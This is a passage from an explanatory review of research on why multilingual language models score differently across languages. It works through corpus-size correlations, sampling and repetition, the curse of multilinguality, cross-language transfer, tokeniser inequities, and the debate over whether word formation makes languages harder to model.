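| Swahili | 50,000 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

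Hu and colleagues report that the English Wikipedia had about 120 times as many articles as the Swahili one and 200 times as many as the Yoruba one. Counting articles understates the difference in the amount of text, because articles in small Wikipedias tend to be shorter. Wu and Dredze measured the size of the Wikipedia files and found 15.5 GB for English and 10 MB for Yoruba, a ratio of about 1,550. A Wikipedia in the middle of their list of 99 languages is about 1% of the size of the English one.

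CC100, the web corpus that Conneau and colleagues built for XLM-R, is uneven in a different way from Wikipedia. Russian has almost as many gigabytes of text as English, and Yoruba isn't among the listed languages. Mongolian has 6 million tokens in Wikipedia and 248 million in CC100, so a researcher could class its amount of text as tiny or middling depending on the corpus.

The last column comes from *InfoXLM* (2020), which rebuilt CC100 from the published recipe. Its version has more than twice as much English as the original, nearly three times as much Turkish and less than half as much Thai. The ratio of English to Swahili rose from 188 to about 2,400. Comparing corpus sizes from one version with test scores from a model trained on the other will give a misleading correlation.

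Web pages are still spread very unevenly across languages. Guo and Sasano, in *What Determines Multilingual LLM Performance?*, combined twelve monthly releases of Common Crawl, from August 2024 to July 2025. Excluding Latin, only 37 languages each made up more than 0.1% of the pages.

### A worked correlation

The usual measure of how closely two quantities move together is Pearson's correlation coefficient:

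*r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)*

Here *x* is a language's corpus size, *y* is its score, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages over all languages. The value of *r* is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no straight-line relationship. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in scores that a straight line accounts for, so if *r* is 0.8, the line accounts for 64% of it.

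A straight-line fit works poorly with raw corpus sizes because it counts every added gibibyte equally, while extra text helps a model less when it already has a lot. In CC100, Hindi has about 19 GiB more text than Swahili, and English has about 23 GiB more than Russian. These differences are similar in size, but the first is a more than twelvefold increase and the second is an increase of only 8%. Wu and Dredze cite research on English in which exponential growth in pretraining text produced only linear gains. Taking the logarithm of corpus size makes every tenfold increase count the same.

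The table below pairs CC100 sizes with the XNLI scores that Liang and colleagues reported for XLM-R base.

| Language | Size (GiB) | Logarithm of size | XNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 300.8 | 2.48 | 84.6 |
| German | 66.6 | 1.82 | 77.0 |
| Russian | 278.0 | 2.44 | 75.5 |
| Hindi | 20.2 | 1.31 | 69.8 |
| Urdu | 5.7 | 0.76 | 65.1 |
| Swahili | 1.6 | 0.20 | 64.7 |

To calculate the correlation with the logarithm:

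1. Find the averages, which are 1.50 for the logarithm and 72.8 for accuracy.
2. Subtract the averages from each language's values. Swahili is 1.30 below average in size and 8.1 below in accuracy.
3. Multiply each language's two differences together and add up the products. Swahili contributes 10.5, and the total is 32.3.
4. Square the differences and add them up separately, which gives 4.22 for size and 298 for accuracy.
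5. Divide: 32.3 / √(4.22 × 298) = 0.91.

The same calculation with raw sizes instead of their logarithms gives 0.83. The choice of languages affects the result even more, as the rest of XNLI's fifteen languages show.

| Languages included | Raw size | Logarithm of size |
|---|---|---|
| The six above | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| The same without English | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| All fifteen | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Fourteen, without English | 0.40 | 0.79 |
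| Twelve, without English, Swahili and Urdu | 0.19 | 0.40 |

Including English strengthens the correlation between scores and the raw amount of training text, but makes little difference to the correlation with the logarithm of that amount. It makes sense to exclude English because XLM-R learned the task from English examples, and the English test items are the only ones that aren't translations. English would therefore probably score highest even with an ordinary amount of training text.

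Most of the logarithmic relationship disappears without Swahili and Urdu, as the last row shows. These two have by far the least text of the fifteen languages and the lowest scores. Among the twelve languages left, which have between 20 and 278 GiB of text, corpus size is a poor guide to which will score higher. Spanish has less than half as much text as Vietnamese but scores 4.4 points more. GPT-4o likewise did better in Catalan than in English in the comprehension test with 12 languages.

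The best-fitting line for the six languages rises by 7.6 points for every tenfold increase in training text, which can't be read from the correlation alone. The line predicts 80.0% for Russian, which scores 75.5%. Because there are only six languages, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.91 is wide, from about 0.4 to 0.99.

The correlation also depends on whether text is measured in gigabytes or tokens. Computers usually store an English letter in one byte, a Cyrillic letter in two and a Thai or Hindi letter in three, so gigabytes exaggerate the amount of Cyrillic, Thai and Hindi text. Russian has 92% as many gigabytes as English in CC100 but only 42% as many tokens. Counting tokens raises the logarithmic correlation for the six languages from 0.91 to 0.96. But the token counts have faults too. Conneau and colleagues list 6.5 million tokens for 84.6 GiB of Ukrainian, which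 can't be right.

### What XTREME found

Hu and colleagues correlated scores with the number of Wikipedia articles in each language.

| Task | mBERT | XLM | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| PAWS-X | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| XQuAD | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| MLQA | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| TyDi QA | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| BUCC | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Tatoeba | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
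| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Name recognition | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

For mBERT, the correlation between scores and the amount of training text is about 0.8 on most tasks and about 0.35 on the two that require a label for every word. Hu and colleagues conclude that models can't fully use what they learn in pretraining when the task is about syntax. The 0.95 correlation for BUCC is less reliable because it comes from only four languages.

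Hu and colleagues fitted a straight line to the raw article counts, and English had two and a half times as many articles as any other language. One point that far from the rest can largely determine a correlation. If English is left out of their scores for individual languages, mBERT's correlation falls from 0.87 to 0.60 on MLQA and from 0.82 to 0.57 on TyDi QA. The changes are smaller on the other tests: it falls from 0.80 to 0.75 on XQuAD and from 0.79 to 0.78 on XNLI, and rises from 0.81 to 0.88 on PAWS-X. English therefore explains a good part of the correlation on MLQA and TyDi QA, but not on the other three tests.

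Using the logarithm of the amount of training text also strengthens mBERT's correlation on XNLI, from 0.79 to 0.91 with English included and from 0.78 to 0.88 without it. The relationship between the amount of text and XNLI scores was therefore somewhat stronger than the published correlation indicates.

XLM-R's correlations are lower, which Hu and colleagues attribute to its training on web pages instead of Wikipedia. This is reasonable, but the size of XLM-R's own corpus, CC100, doesn't predict its scores much better. On XNLI, the correlation is only 0.57 for raw CC100 sizes, compared with 0.75 for Wikipedia articles. With logarithms, it is 0.79 for CC100 and 0.75 for Wikipedia. The correlation of only 0.14 on TyDi QA probably has more to do with XLM-R's oddly low Korean and English scores on that task.

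### When labelled data grows with the corpus

Unlike in XTREME, Wu and Dredze fine-tuned and tested mBERT in the same language to find out how well it represents each language on its own. They covered 99 languages for named entity recognition and 54 for part-of-speech tagging and parsing.

mBERT did as well as older methods or better in most languages. For the 30% with the smallest Wikipedias (under about 44 MB), its scores fell much faster than those of the older methods, and in name recognition it ended up more than 10 points behind in the very smallest. This happened even though mBERT's developers had deliberately given small languages extra weight in training.

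Wu and Dredze then fitted a regression, which estimates how much the score changes with one factor while holding the others fixed. With Wikipedia size as the only factor, each doubling of a language's Wikipedia went with an F1 score about 1.5 points higher. Once they added the number of labelled training sentences, each doubling of Wikipedia size went with a score 1.4 points lower, and each doubling of labelled sentences went with a score 2.9 points higher.

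The labelled data for this task comes from Wikipedia, so a language with a large Wikipedia also has many labelled sentences, and a regression can't easily separate their effects. The result is therefore no reason to think that more text makes mBERT worse, but it does show that much of the simple correlation came from labelled data. Wu and Dredze themselves say that such an analysis can't explain why mBERT does poorly in small languages.

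### Corpus size against similarity to English

Languages with a lot of text also tend to resemble English, so either factor could explain their scores. Lauscher and colleagues compared the two explanations by correlating the scores of mBERT and XLM-R base with corpus size and with several kinds of similarity to English. They took the similarities from a database that describes each language's grammar, sounds, family and location. English was the training language and wasn't among the 10 to 14 test languages for each task.

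| Task | Size, mBERT | Syntax, mBERT | Size, XLM-R | Syntax, XLM-R | Sounds, XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Name recognition | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| XNLI | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| XQuAD | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Lauscher and colleagues conclude that corpus size matters more for tasks that depend on meaning, and similarity more for tagging and parsing. The contrast within the size columns supports this conclusion and agrees with XTREME. But on XNLI, a task that depends on meaning, syntactic similarity correlates with scores better than corpus size does for both models.

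In the last column, XLM-R's scores on four of the five tasks correlate with how similar a language sounds to English, which is surprising because the model processes only text. Similar sounds can hardly help a model find an answer in a written paragraph. More likely, phonological similarity is correlated, in these particular languages, with something else that does affect scores. The same could be true of the measures in the other columns.

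They also combined the factors to predict scores. For each language in turn, they fitted a regression to the other languages and used it to predict that language's score. For XLM-R on XNLI, the procedure selected syntax and size with almost equal weights, and its predictions were off by 2.0 points on average. For XQuAD, it selected only size for mBERT and only sounds for XLM-R. Lauscher and colleagues warn that the factors correlate with one another, so a factor it didn't select may still matter. The samples are also small. With ten languages, a correlation of 0.81 has a 95% interval from about 0.37 to 0.95, so most comparisons within the table are unsafe.

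*Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (2025) reached a clearer conclusion on a narrower task, such as judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Accuracy correlated strongly with the logarithm of the amount of pretraining text in a language for XLM-R, mBERT and BLOOM, a generative model whose developers published its language mix. Syntactic similarity correlated with accuracy less strongly and less consistently, and was itself highly correlated with the amount of text. The study concludes that the apparent benefit of training on many languages came from differences in the amount of text.

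### Prompted models and undisclosed training data

Developers of later models rarely publish how much text they used in each language, so researchers often have to guess. Ahuja and colleagues had no figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they used the language mix of GPT-3 as a stand-in. The number of tokens in a language correlated significantly with scores on XNLI, PAWS-X, XCOPA and XQuAD. The relationship appeared even with an older model's data, which suggests it is fairly robust. The other tasks showed no significant correlation, but this is harder to interpret because GPT-3's language mix may not match that of the newer models.

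Guo and Sasano ran the most direct recent comparison, published in March 2026. They tested six open models on Belebele's reading questions, on the harder MMLU-ProX exam, and on translating English sentences into another language and back. They measured corpus size as the logarithm of the number of Common Crawl pages, and syntactic distance from English with an updated version of the database that Lauscher and colleagues used.

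| Model | Belebele, text | Belebele, distance | MMLU-ProX, text | MMLU-ProX, distance | Translation, text | Translation, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | −0.41 | 0.50 | −0.60 | 0.40 | −0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.48 | 0.69 | −0.73 | 0.40 | −0.63 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.28 | −0.60 | 0.61 | −0.78 | 0.20 | −0.72 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.46 | −0.45 | 0.82 | −0.63 | 0.47 | −0.61 |
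| Qwen3 14B | 0.55 | −0.49 | 0.80 | −0.65 | 0.41 | −0.65 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.58 | −0.46 | 0.57 | −0.59 | 0.51 | −0.60 |

Scores rose with the amount of text and fell with distance in all 18 cases. Distance had the stronger correlation in 11 of them, including all six for translation. On average, the amount of text correlated at 0.54 with Belebele scores, 0.67 with MMLU-ProX scores and 0.40 with translation scores. These correlations are mostly lower than those for mBERT, but the comparison isn't fair because Guo and Sasano left out every language below 0.1% of Common Crawl. Leaving out the languages with the least text can shrink a correlation considerably, as the XNLI example shows.

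Guo and Sasano also combined text and distance into one score, choosing the weights that gave the highest correlation. The correlation reached 0.87 for two Qwen3 models on MMLU-ProX. The combined score could not do worse than either factor alone, because the procedure could give one factor a weight of zero and they tested the weights on the same languages they had used to choose them. Guo and Sasano nevertheless take the lack of any clearly worse result as evidence that the two factors complement each other. The size of the improvement is better evidence. For Qwen3 32B on translation, the correlation rose from 0.60 with distance alone to 0.74. For Gemma 3 it did not improve, so text added nothing there that distance hadn't already captured.

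### Whether the correlation survives near the ceiling

Scores near the maximum have little room to differ, so their correlation with corpus size might disappear. Gemma 3 may be an example. Its scores correlated only weakly with corpus size on Belebele (0.28), but more strongly on the harder MMLU-ProX (0.61).

A ceiling can't be the whole reason, because it should also have weakened the correlation between Gemma 3's Belebele scores and syntactic distance, which was still −0.60. Google may have trained Gemma 3 on a more even mix of languages than Common Crawl contains, which would make page counts a poor guide to its training data.

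Anthropic's relative scores allow a rougher test on models that really are near the ceiling. The table uses the four languages reported earlier (Spanish, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba) and the logarithm of each language's 2019 Wikipedia article count.

| Model | Range of relative scores | Correlation | Points per tenfold increase in articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3.5 | 46.1 to 94.6 | 0.93 | 24.3 |
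| Haiku 5.5 | 87.0 to 98.1 | 0.78 | 4.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 98.5 to 99.8 | 0.89 | 0.6 |

Scores correlate with the amount of training text about as strongly for Fable 5.2 as for Haiku 3.5, but the amount of text makes only a fortieth as much difference to Fable 5.2's scores. A correlation measures how well the points fit a line, whatever its slope, so a model's scores can still correlate with corpus size when corpus size hardly matters any more on this exam.

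Four languages are too few to establish the correlation, which would have to exceed 0.95 to be significant by the usual test. The article counts are old, and Anthropic tested the first model on a different version of the exam from the other two. The slope flattens far too much for these problems to explain.

### Wealth, speakers and tokenisers

The amount of text in a language depends on who speaks it. In *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021) examined what attracts researchers to a language, though they didn't relate scores to corpus size. They searched more than 60,000 papers on language technology for the names of languages, then tried to predict the number of papers per language from its number of speakers and from their share of the world's economic output.

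Economic output was a much better predictor than the number of speakers. On a standard measure of how well a model predicts cases it hasn't seen, the model that used only speaker numbers scored 69.8 lower than the one that used economic output, a gap more than five times the standard error. The output estimates are crude, though. Blasi and colleagues gave Nahuatl 1.3% of Mexico's output because its speakers are 1.3% of the population, which assumes they earn as much as other Mexicans.

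*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) compared the number of speakers of each language with the number of language models available for it online, among languages with at least one model. A language with ten times as many speakers had about twice as many models. With both quantities on a logarithmic scale, the number of speakers accounted for only 30% of the variation in the number of models. Breton, for example, has around 200,000 speakers and as many models as Igbo, which has around 31 million.

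Wealth could therefore raise scores in several ways. Speakers of a rich country's language write more web pages, and they also pay for more labelled data, better translations of tests and more attention from developers. Many of the richest countries speak European languages related to English and written in the same script. A correlation between scores and corpus size reflects all of these factors.

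Tokenisers add another complication. Developers build them from the same unbalanced text, and they split words into more pieces in languages with little of it. Researchers call the average number of tokens per word *fertility*. *The Token Tax* (2025) related fertility to accuracy for ten models in five exam subjects, with an emphasis on African languages. Accuracy fell as fertility rose in all 50 regressions, but the relationship was statistically significant in only 24. The study acknowledges that fertility is partly a proxy for the amount of training data. Ahuja and colleagues found the same overlap, although data size explained some patterns that fertility did not.

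A single language can change which factor looks more important. In *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* (2020), measures of how a tokeniser splits words at first seemed to predict performance better than corpus size did. But the sample included IndoBERT, an Indonesian model that did worse than the others, and removing Indonesian made the correlation with corpus size much stronger.

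## Why corpus size explains only part of the gap

A model can score quite differently in two languages for which it had the same amount of text. This can happen because developers repeat some languages' text more often than others', all the languages share one set of parameters, text in one language can improve performance in another, and tokenisers split text in some languages into far more pieces. Researchers have retrained models with one thing changed and found causal evidence that sampling, the number of languages, the choice of added languages and vocabulary size all affect performance. The evidence is mostly correlational on what kind of similarity between languages helps most, and on whether complex word formation makes a language harder to learn.

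### Sampling and repetition

The rule that XLM and XLM-R use to favour small languages can be written as a formula. If *pᵢ* is a language's share of the available text, its share of training is

*qᵢ = pᵢ^α / Σ pⱼ^α*

where the sum runs over all the languages. With α = 1, each language's share of training equals its share of the text. With α = 0, all languages get the same share.

XLM-R raises each language's share of the corpus to the power α = 0.3, then divides each result by their sum. For two languages with shares of 99% and 1%, the first step gives 0.997 and 0.251, and the second gives the smaller language 20% of training.

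Training therefore uses each text in the small language about 20 times as often as it would under proportional sampling, and each text in the large language slightly less often. As a result, a text in the small language comes up about 25 times as often as one in the large language. The effect is stronger in XLM-R's own corpus, which has 188 times as much English as Swahili. The rule draws English only about five times as often as Swahili, so each Swahili text comes up roughly 39 times as often as each English one.

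Conneau and colleagues tested several values of α on a model of 100 languages. Higher values improved results in English and French, and lower values improved them in Swahili and Urdu. They chose 0.3 because it gave the best overall performance.

Repeated text is worth less than new text, however. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, a study of 774 training runs by researchers at Google and several universities, estimated how quickly its value declines. If a language has *U* tokens of distinct text and the model trains on *D* tokens of it, with *D* larger than *U*, the training is worth as much as this number of new tokens:

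*U × [1 + (1 − exp(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]*

The constant λ sets how fast repetition loses its value. If λ were 0.1, for example, training on the text 20 times would be worth about 9.5 times as much as training on it once, and no amount of repetition could raise that above 11 times. In the ATLAS experiments, Hindi and Swahili, which each had less than 0.3% as many tokens as English in the training corpus, showed diminishing returns after many repetitions. Repeated sampling can partly make up for a language's lack of text, but it can't supply words and facts that the text doesn't contain.

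### The curse of multilinguality

The usual explanation for the curse of multilinguality is that languages compete for a fixed number of parameters. Conneau and colleagues, who named the curse, measured it on XNLI. Training on 15 languages instead of 7 improved the results, especially in languages with little text, but adding more made them worse. Average accuracy over the same seven languages fell from 71.8% with 7 training languages to 67.7% with 100.

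The paper also compares models trained on one language with a model trained on seven. The table gives XNLI accuracy in five of those languages for models trained on Wikipedia or on the larger web corpus.

| Language | Wikipedia, one language | Wikipedia, seven languages | Web, one language | Web, seven languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.5 | 82.3 | 86.7 | 85.7 |
| German | 80.0 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
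| Chinese | 77.7 | 73.1 | 79.5 | 74.8 |
| Swahili | 60.1 | 60.8 | 70.8 | 71.2 |
| Urdu | 57.3 | 62.3 | 65.1 | 66.9 |

Sharing a model helped Swahili and Urdu and hurt the other languages. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the seven-language model learned the task from English examples, while the German model, for instance, presumably learned it from machine-translated ones. The table also shows that adding text can greatly help a language that has little. Switching from Wikipedia to web text raised the Swahili-only model's score by almost 11 points and the English-only model's by about 2.

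Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, ran a much larger controlled experiment. They trained over 10,000 small models, covering 252 languages, and varied the amount of text in the target language and in ten other languages, how similar those languages were to the target, and model size. They kept each target language's tokeniser fixed, so differences in tokenisation couldn't explain the results. To measure the effect of the added languages, they estimated how much text in the target language alone would have produced an equally good model.

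When the target language had only 1 million tokens, adding 100 million tokens in similar languages helped as much as having 33% more text in the target language. Adding dissimilar languages helped as much as having 22% more. It therefore took about 300 tokens in similar languages to match the benefit of one extra token in the target language.

When the target language had 1 billion tokens, adding another billion in other languages hurt the largest models as much as removing 63% of the target-language text, and the smallest as much as removing 88%. Surprisingly, similar languages did slightly more harm here than dissimilar ones. Chang and colleagues conclude that training on many languages may not be the best choice for any of them. But their largest models had only about 45 million parameters, a twelfth as many as XLM-R, so the losses are probably much smaller in the models people now use.

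A possible objection to Conneau and colleagues' experiment is that a model trained on more languages may get less training in each. Pfeiffer, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers*, address this by giving every model the same number of examples per language. They still describe a fall in performance as the number of languages grows, so reduced training can't be the whole cause. Their solution is to give each language some parameters of its own, so that adding a language also makes the model larger.

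### What larger models change

Conneau and colleagues found that a somewhat larger model with 30 languages could match the one with 7. A still larger model with 100 languages fell slightly short, which they attribute to a vocabulary that had stayed the same size. XLM-R, with 550 million parameters, scored 91.8 on a set of English tests, against 92.8 for RoBERTa, a comparable English-only model. At that size, learning 99 other languages reduced performance in English only slightly.

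Making XLM-R much larger raised its scores only modestly. In *Larger-Scale Transformers for Multilingual Masked Language Modeling*, Goyal, Du and colleagues (2021) trained versions with 3.5 billion and 10.7 billion parameters, about 6 and 20 times as many as the original. Their XNLI averages were only 1.8 and 2.4 points higher. If limited capacity were the main reason for XLM-R's gap between English and other languages, about 9 points in Conneau and colleagues' results, one would expect a larger gain.

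### How much an added language costs

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, from the model's size and the amount of training text. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* (2024) divided 23 languages into five families and used such a formula to find the best share of the training text for each family. The best shares for models with 85 million parameters also worked well at 1.2 billion, so developers can look for a good mix using small, cheap models.

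Longpre and colleagues object that this formula takes no account of help from outside a language's own family. The families are also questionable. The one called Indic includes Tamil and Telugu, which linguists put in a separate family, Dravidian. ATLAS instead predicts the loss in a language from the size of the model, *N*, and an effective amount of text, *D*:

*L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b*

Here *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited text and parameters, and the experiments determine the other constants. The effective amount of text is the language's own text plus a weighted amount from other languages, all discounted for repetition. Up to three of these other languages have their own weights, and the rest share one.

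A version of the formula that used only a language's own text accounted for 70% of the variation in loss among multilingual training runs, while a version that also included the other languages' text accounted for 98%. For mixes of languages that the researchers hadn't used to fit the formula, giving some languages their own weights raised the share of variation explained from 66% to 82%. These percentages describe differences between training runs, averaged over eight languages, so they don't measure how much of the gap to English comes from other languages' text.

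To estimate the cost of covering more languages, Longpre and colleagues fitted a second formula, in which *K* is the number of languages and *D* is now the amount of text in each:

*L = L∞ + A·K^φ/N^a + B·K^ψ/D^b*

ATLAS found φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. Because φ is positive, adding languages raises the loss unless the model grows. Each language does need slightly less text of its own when the model learns others too, since ψ is negative. The table shows what it takes to add languages without raising the loss in the existing ones. The last row comes from the ATLAS paper, and the others follow from it.

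| Number of languages | Parameters | Total text | Text per language | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more | 2% more | 7% more | 3% less | 10% more |
| Twice as many | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 17% less | 2.0 times |
| Four times as many | 1.4 times | 2.7 times | 32% less | 3.8 times |

By this formula, a developer adding an eleventh language to a ten-language model would need about 2% more parameters and 7% more text. The formula roughly agrees with the older XLM experiments. Going from 7 languages to 30 would take about 1.4 times as many parameters, and by a rough count the larger model that kept up with 30 languages had that many. Going to 100 languages would take 1.9 times as many, and the model that fell short had about 1.8 times.

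The curse therefore looks fairly mild for a developer who can afford a larger model, but the estimate assumes that every language has the same amount of text and ignores repetition. For a language with little text, a developer can easily add parameters but may not be able to find more text, because it may not exist.

Later work suggests that formulas should account for repetition. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) studies models that use only some of their parameters for each token. On new mixes of 12 languages, a formula that accounts for repetition had 74% less error than the best of four formulas adapted from earlier work. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) argues that a good formula should both predict accurately and lead developers to a mix of languages that lowers the loss.

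### How languages help one another

The weights in ATLAS show how a language can score higher than expected from the amount of its own text. Suppose a language has 1 billion tokens and a close relative has 100 billion. If each token in the relative is worth 0.02 of a token in the language, the model learns the language as if it had 3 billion tokens. The model would do better in that language than in an otherwise similar one with 2 billion tokens and no relatives.

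To find out which languages help which, Longpre and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters on pairs of languages, with half the text in each. They compared these with models trained on one language for 42 billion tokens. A pair scored zero if the two-language model needed 84 billion tokens to do as well in the target language, because it had then seen 42 billion tokens in that language and the other language had made no difference. A model that needed 63 billion tokens would score 0.5, and one that needed more than 84 billion would score below zero. They measured 80 of the 1,444 pairs directly and estimated the rest.

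English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of the 30 languages in the study's main chart. French was among the top five for 16, Spanish for 13 and, more surprisingly, Hebrew for 11. Related languages such as Spanish and Catalan, or Swedish and Norwegian, helped each other. But the average score was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts, so the typical pair seems to have interfered with each other more than helped. Help often went only one way, and across all pairs, how much one language helped another did not correlate significantly with how much it was helped in return.

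Researchers disagree about what makes one language help a model with another. Longpre and colleagues found that a shared script mattered more than a shared family, and suggest that models benefit from having the same word fragments in both languages. In Chang and colleagues' models, by contrast, similarity in syntax accounted for 24.2% of the variation in performance, and adding geographic closeness and shared vocabulary raised this only to 26.4%. An earlier experiment by Artetxe and colleagues, which used a separate vocabulary for each language, showed that transfer doesn't require shared fragments.

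Both studies show by experiment that adding some languages helps more than adding others, but their explanations rest on correlations. Languages with the same script are often related, spoken near each other and alike in grammar. When Chang and colleagues chose similar or dissimilar languages to add, they combined syntax, geography and vocabulary into one measure of similarity, so the experiment itself can't separate their effects.

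Catalan may benefit from related languages. In the comprehension test by Moskvina and colleagues, GPT-4o did much better in Catalan than in Greek, although Catalan has less than half as many tokens as Greek in XLM-R's corpus. OpenAI doesn't publish the language mix of GPT-4o's training data. All three models in the study were more accurate in languages with a vocabulary closer to Spanish. Closeness to English had a weaker effect, which was slightly negative for GPT-4o.

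This evidence is weaker than it looks. Moskvina and colleagues chose Spanish for the comparison after seeing that models did best in it, which biased the comparison in favor of languages like Spanish. They also compared only 12 languages. The results are consistent with the idea that Catalan benefits from Spanish text, but nobody tested this by training GPT-4o without Spanish.

ATLAS tests more directly whether earlier training on many languages helps. Longpre and colleagues continued training a multilingual model on a single language and compared it with a new model trained only on that language. The new model started behind and caught up only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. XLM-R's corpus has fewer than 2 billion tokens of Catalan, so a developer working on a language with that little text would do better to start from a multilingual model.

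### How many tokens a sentence takes

In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) counted the tokens in each version of 2,000 sentences that people had translated into 200 languages. The table gives token counts relative to English for the tokenisers of two OpenAI models.

| Language | GPT-2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 1.9 | 1.5 |
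| German | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Bulgarian | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Standard Arabic | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Burmese | 16.9 | 11.7 |
| Odia | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Shan | 18.8 | 15.1 |

With the GPT-4 tokeniser, "Have a great day!" is five tokens, and the Portuguese *Tenha um ótimo dia!* is eight. A single word for "you" in Shan, a language of Myanmar, is nine. The same text takes almost twelve times as many tokens in Burmese as in English, so a Burmese speaker would pay almost twelve times as much when companies charge by the token, as they often do, and the model would take longer to process the text. If the model could process 8,000 tokens at once, its limit for Burmese would be equivalent to about 700 tokens of English.

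These ratios depend heavily on the tokeniser. Odia needs 12.5 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4's tokeniser, but only 1.2 times as many with that of MuRIL, a model built for Indian languages. Processing text as bytes still leaves languages unequal, since the same content takes over four times as many bytes in Burmese as in Chinese.

*Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* investigated why some languages need more tokens than others by training about 7,000 tokenisers, each on one of 97 languages. Vocabulary size and the rules for splitting text before tokenisation, for example at spaces, both affected the number of tokens. Giving every language a larger vocabulary didn't remove the differences, but choosing a suitable size for each language reduced them considerably.

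It is harder to show that extra tokens lower a model's accuracy. Conneau and colleagues found some experimental evidence when they increased the vocabulary of a 100-language model from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and shrank the rest of the model to keep its total size the same. Average XNLI accuracy rose by 2.8%. A larger vocabulary holds more whole words in each language, which shortens sequences, but it also changes how the model represents those words, so the gain may not come only from the shorter sequences.

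Tokenisation could also make a model less likely to write in a language that takes many tokens. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) finds that, other things being equal, models give a string a lower probability when the tokeniser splits it into several tokens than when it is a single token. The same study cites work by Rust and colleagues in which tokenisers made for one language closed much of the gap between multilingual and single-language models. Some of the gap that seems to come from limited model capacity may therefore come from limited space in the vocabulary.

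### Word formation or mismeasured data?

In agglutinative languages such as Turkish, a word often has a string of endings with one meaning each, as in *evlerinizden*, "from your houses". In fusional languages, one ending tends to combine several meanings. The *-o* of Spanish *hablo*, "I speak", marks person, number and tense. Arnett and Bergen (2024) confirmed in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* that models tend to do worse in agglutinative languages, even after accounting for the amount of training text, the language family and the task. The difference also appeared in the single-language models that Chang and colleagues had trained on equal numbers of tokens.

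Arnett and Bergen then tested three explanations. The first was that tokenisers divide agglutinative words in the wrong places, but the tokenisers placed boundaries between word parts correctly 66% of the time in agglutinative languages and 53% in fusional ones. The second was that agglutinative text takes more tokens. It took 3.5% more, but the number of tokens didn't correlate with how well models did.

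The third explanation is that researchers had measured the training data badly. The same content takes up to five times as many bytes in some languages as in English, a ratio that Arnett and Bergen call the byte premium. They examined Goldfish, another set of single-language models, whose developers had scaled each language's training data by its premium. A language with a premium of 3 would get 30 megabytes of text where English got 10. In these models, average perplexity (how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better) was 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional ones. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), though the reported test statistic, 1.18, would give a p-value of about 0.24, so one of the two numbers is probably a misprint. Arnett and Bergen conclude that no language is harder for a model to learn because of how it forms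 words.

Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) reply in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* that this doesn't follow. The Goldfish models differ from the earlier ones in their languages, tokenisers and training text as well as in the adjustment for bytes, so any of these could have shrunk the difference. Only three languages appear in all of Arnett and Bergen's tests. A p-value of 0.077 also isn't evidence that the two groups are equal. If they were, a difference at least that large would still arise by chance about once in 13 tries.

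Poelman and colleagues also criticise the measures. The word-division test checks only one boundary per word, so a tokeniser that split *gathered* into eight single letters would get a perfect score. Comparing perplexity between models of different languages is unreliable because each model predicts a different text. Two good English translations of the same Spanish sentence can have different perplexities, so the choice of translation could decide whether the English or the Spanish model looks better.

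By Arnett and Bergen's own figures, agglutinative languages needed only 3.5% more tokens for the same content. The earlier models had trained on equal numbers of tokens, so the training text in these languages contained only slightly less information. It is also hard to see how correcting such a small shortfall could remove the difference in performance.

Poelman and colleagues suggest that agglutinative languages are harder because more tokens can plausibly come next. Within words, a token has an average of about seven different neighbours in Finnish and two in English. Lithuanian, a fusional language, has about as many as Estonian, an agglutinative one, so dividing languages into two groups hides a lot of variation. Poelman and colleagues didn't test whether their measure predicts model performance, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

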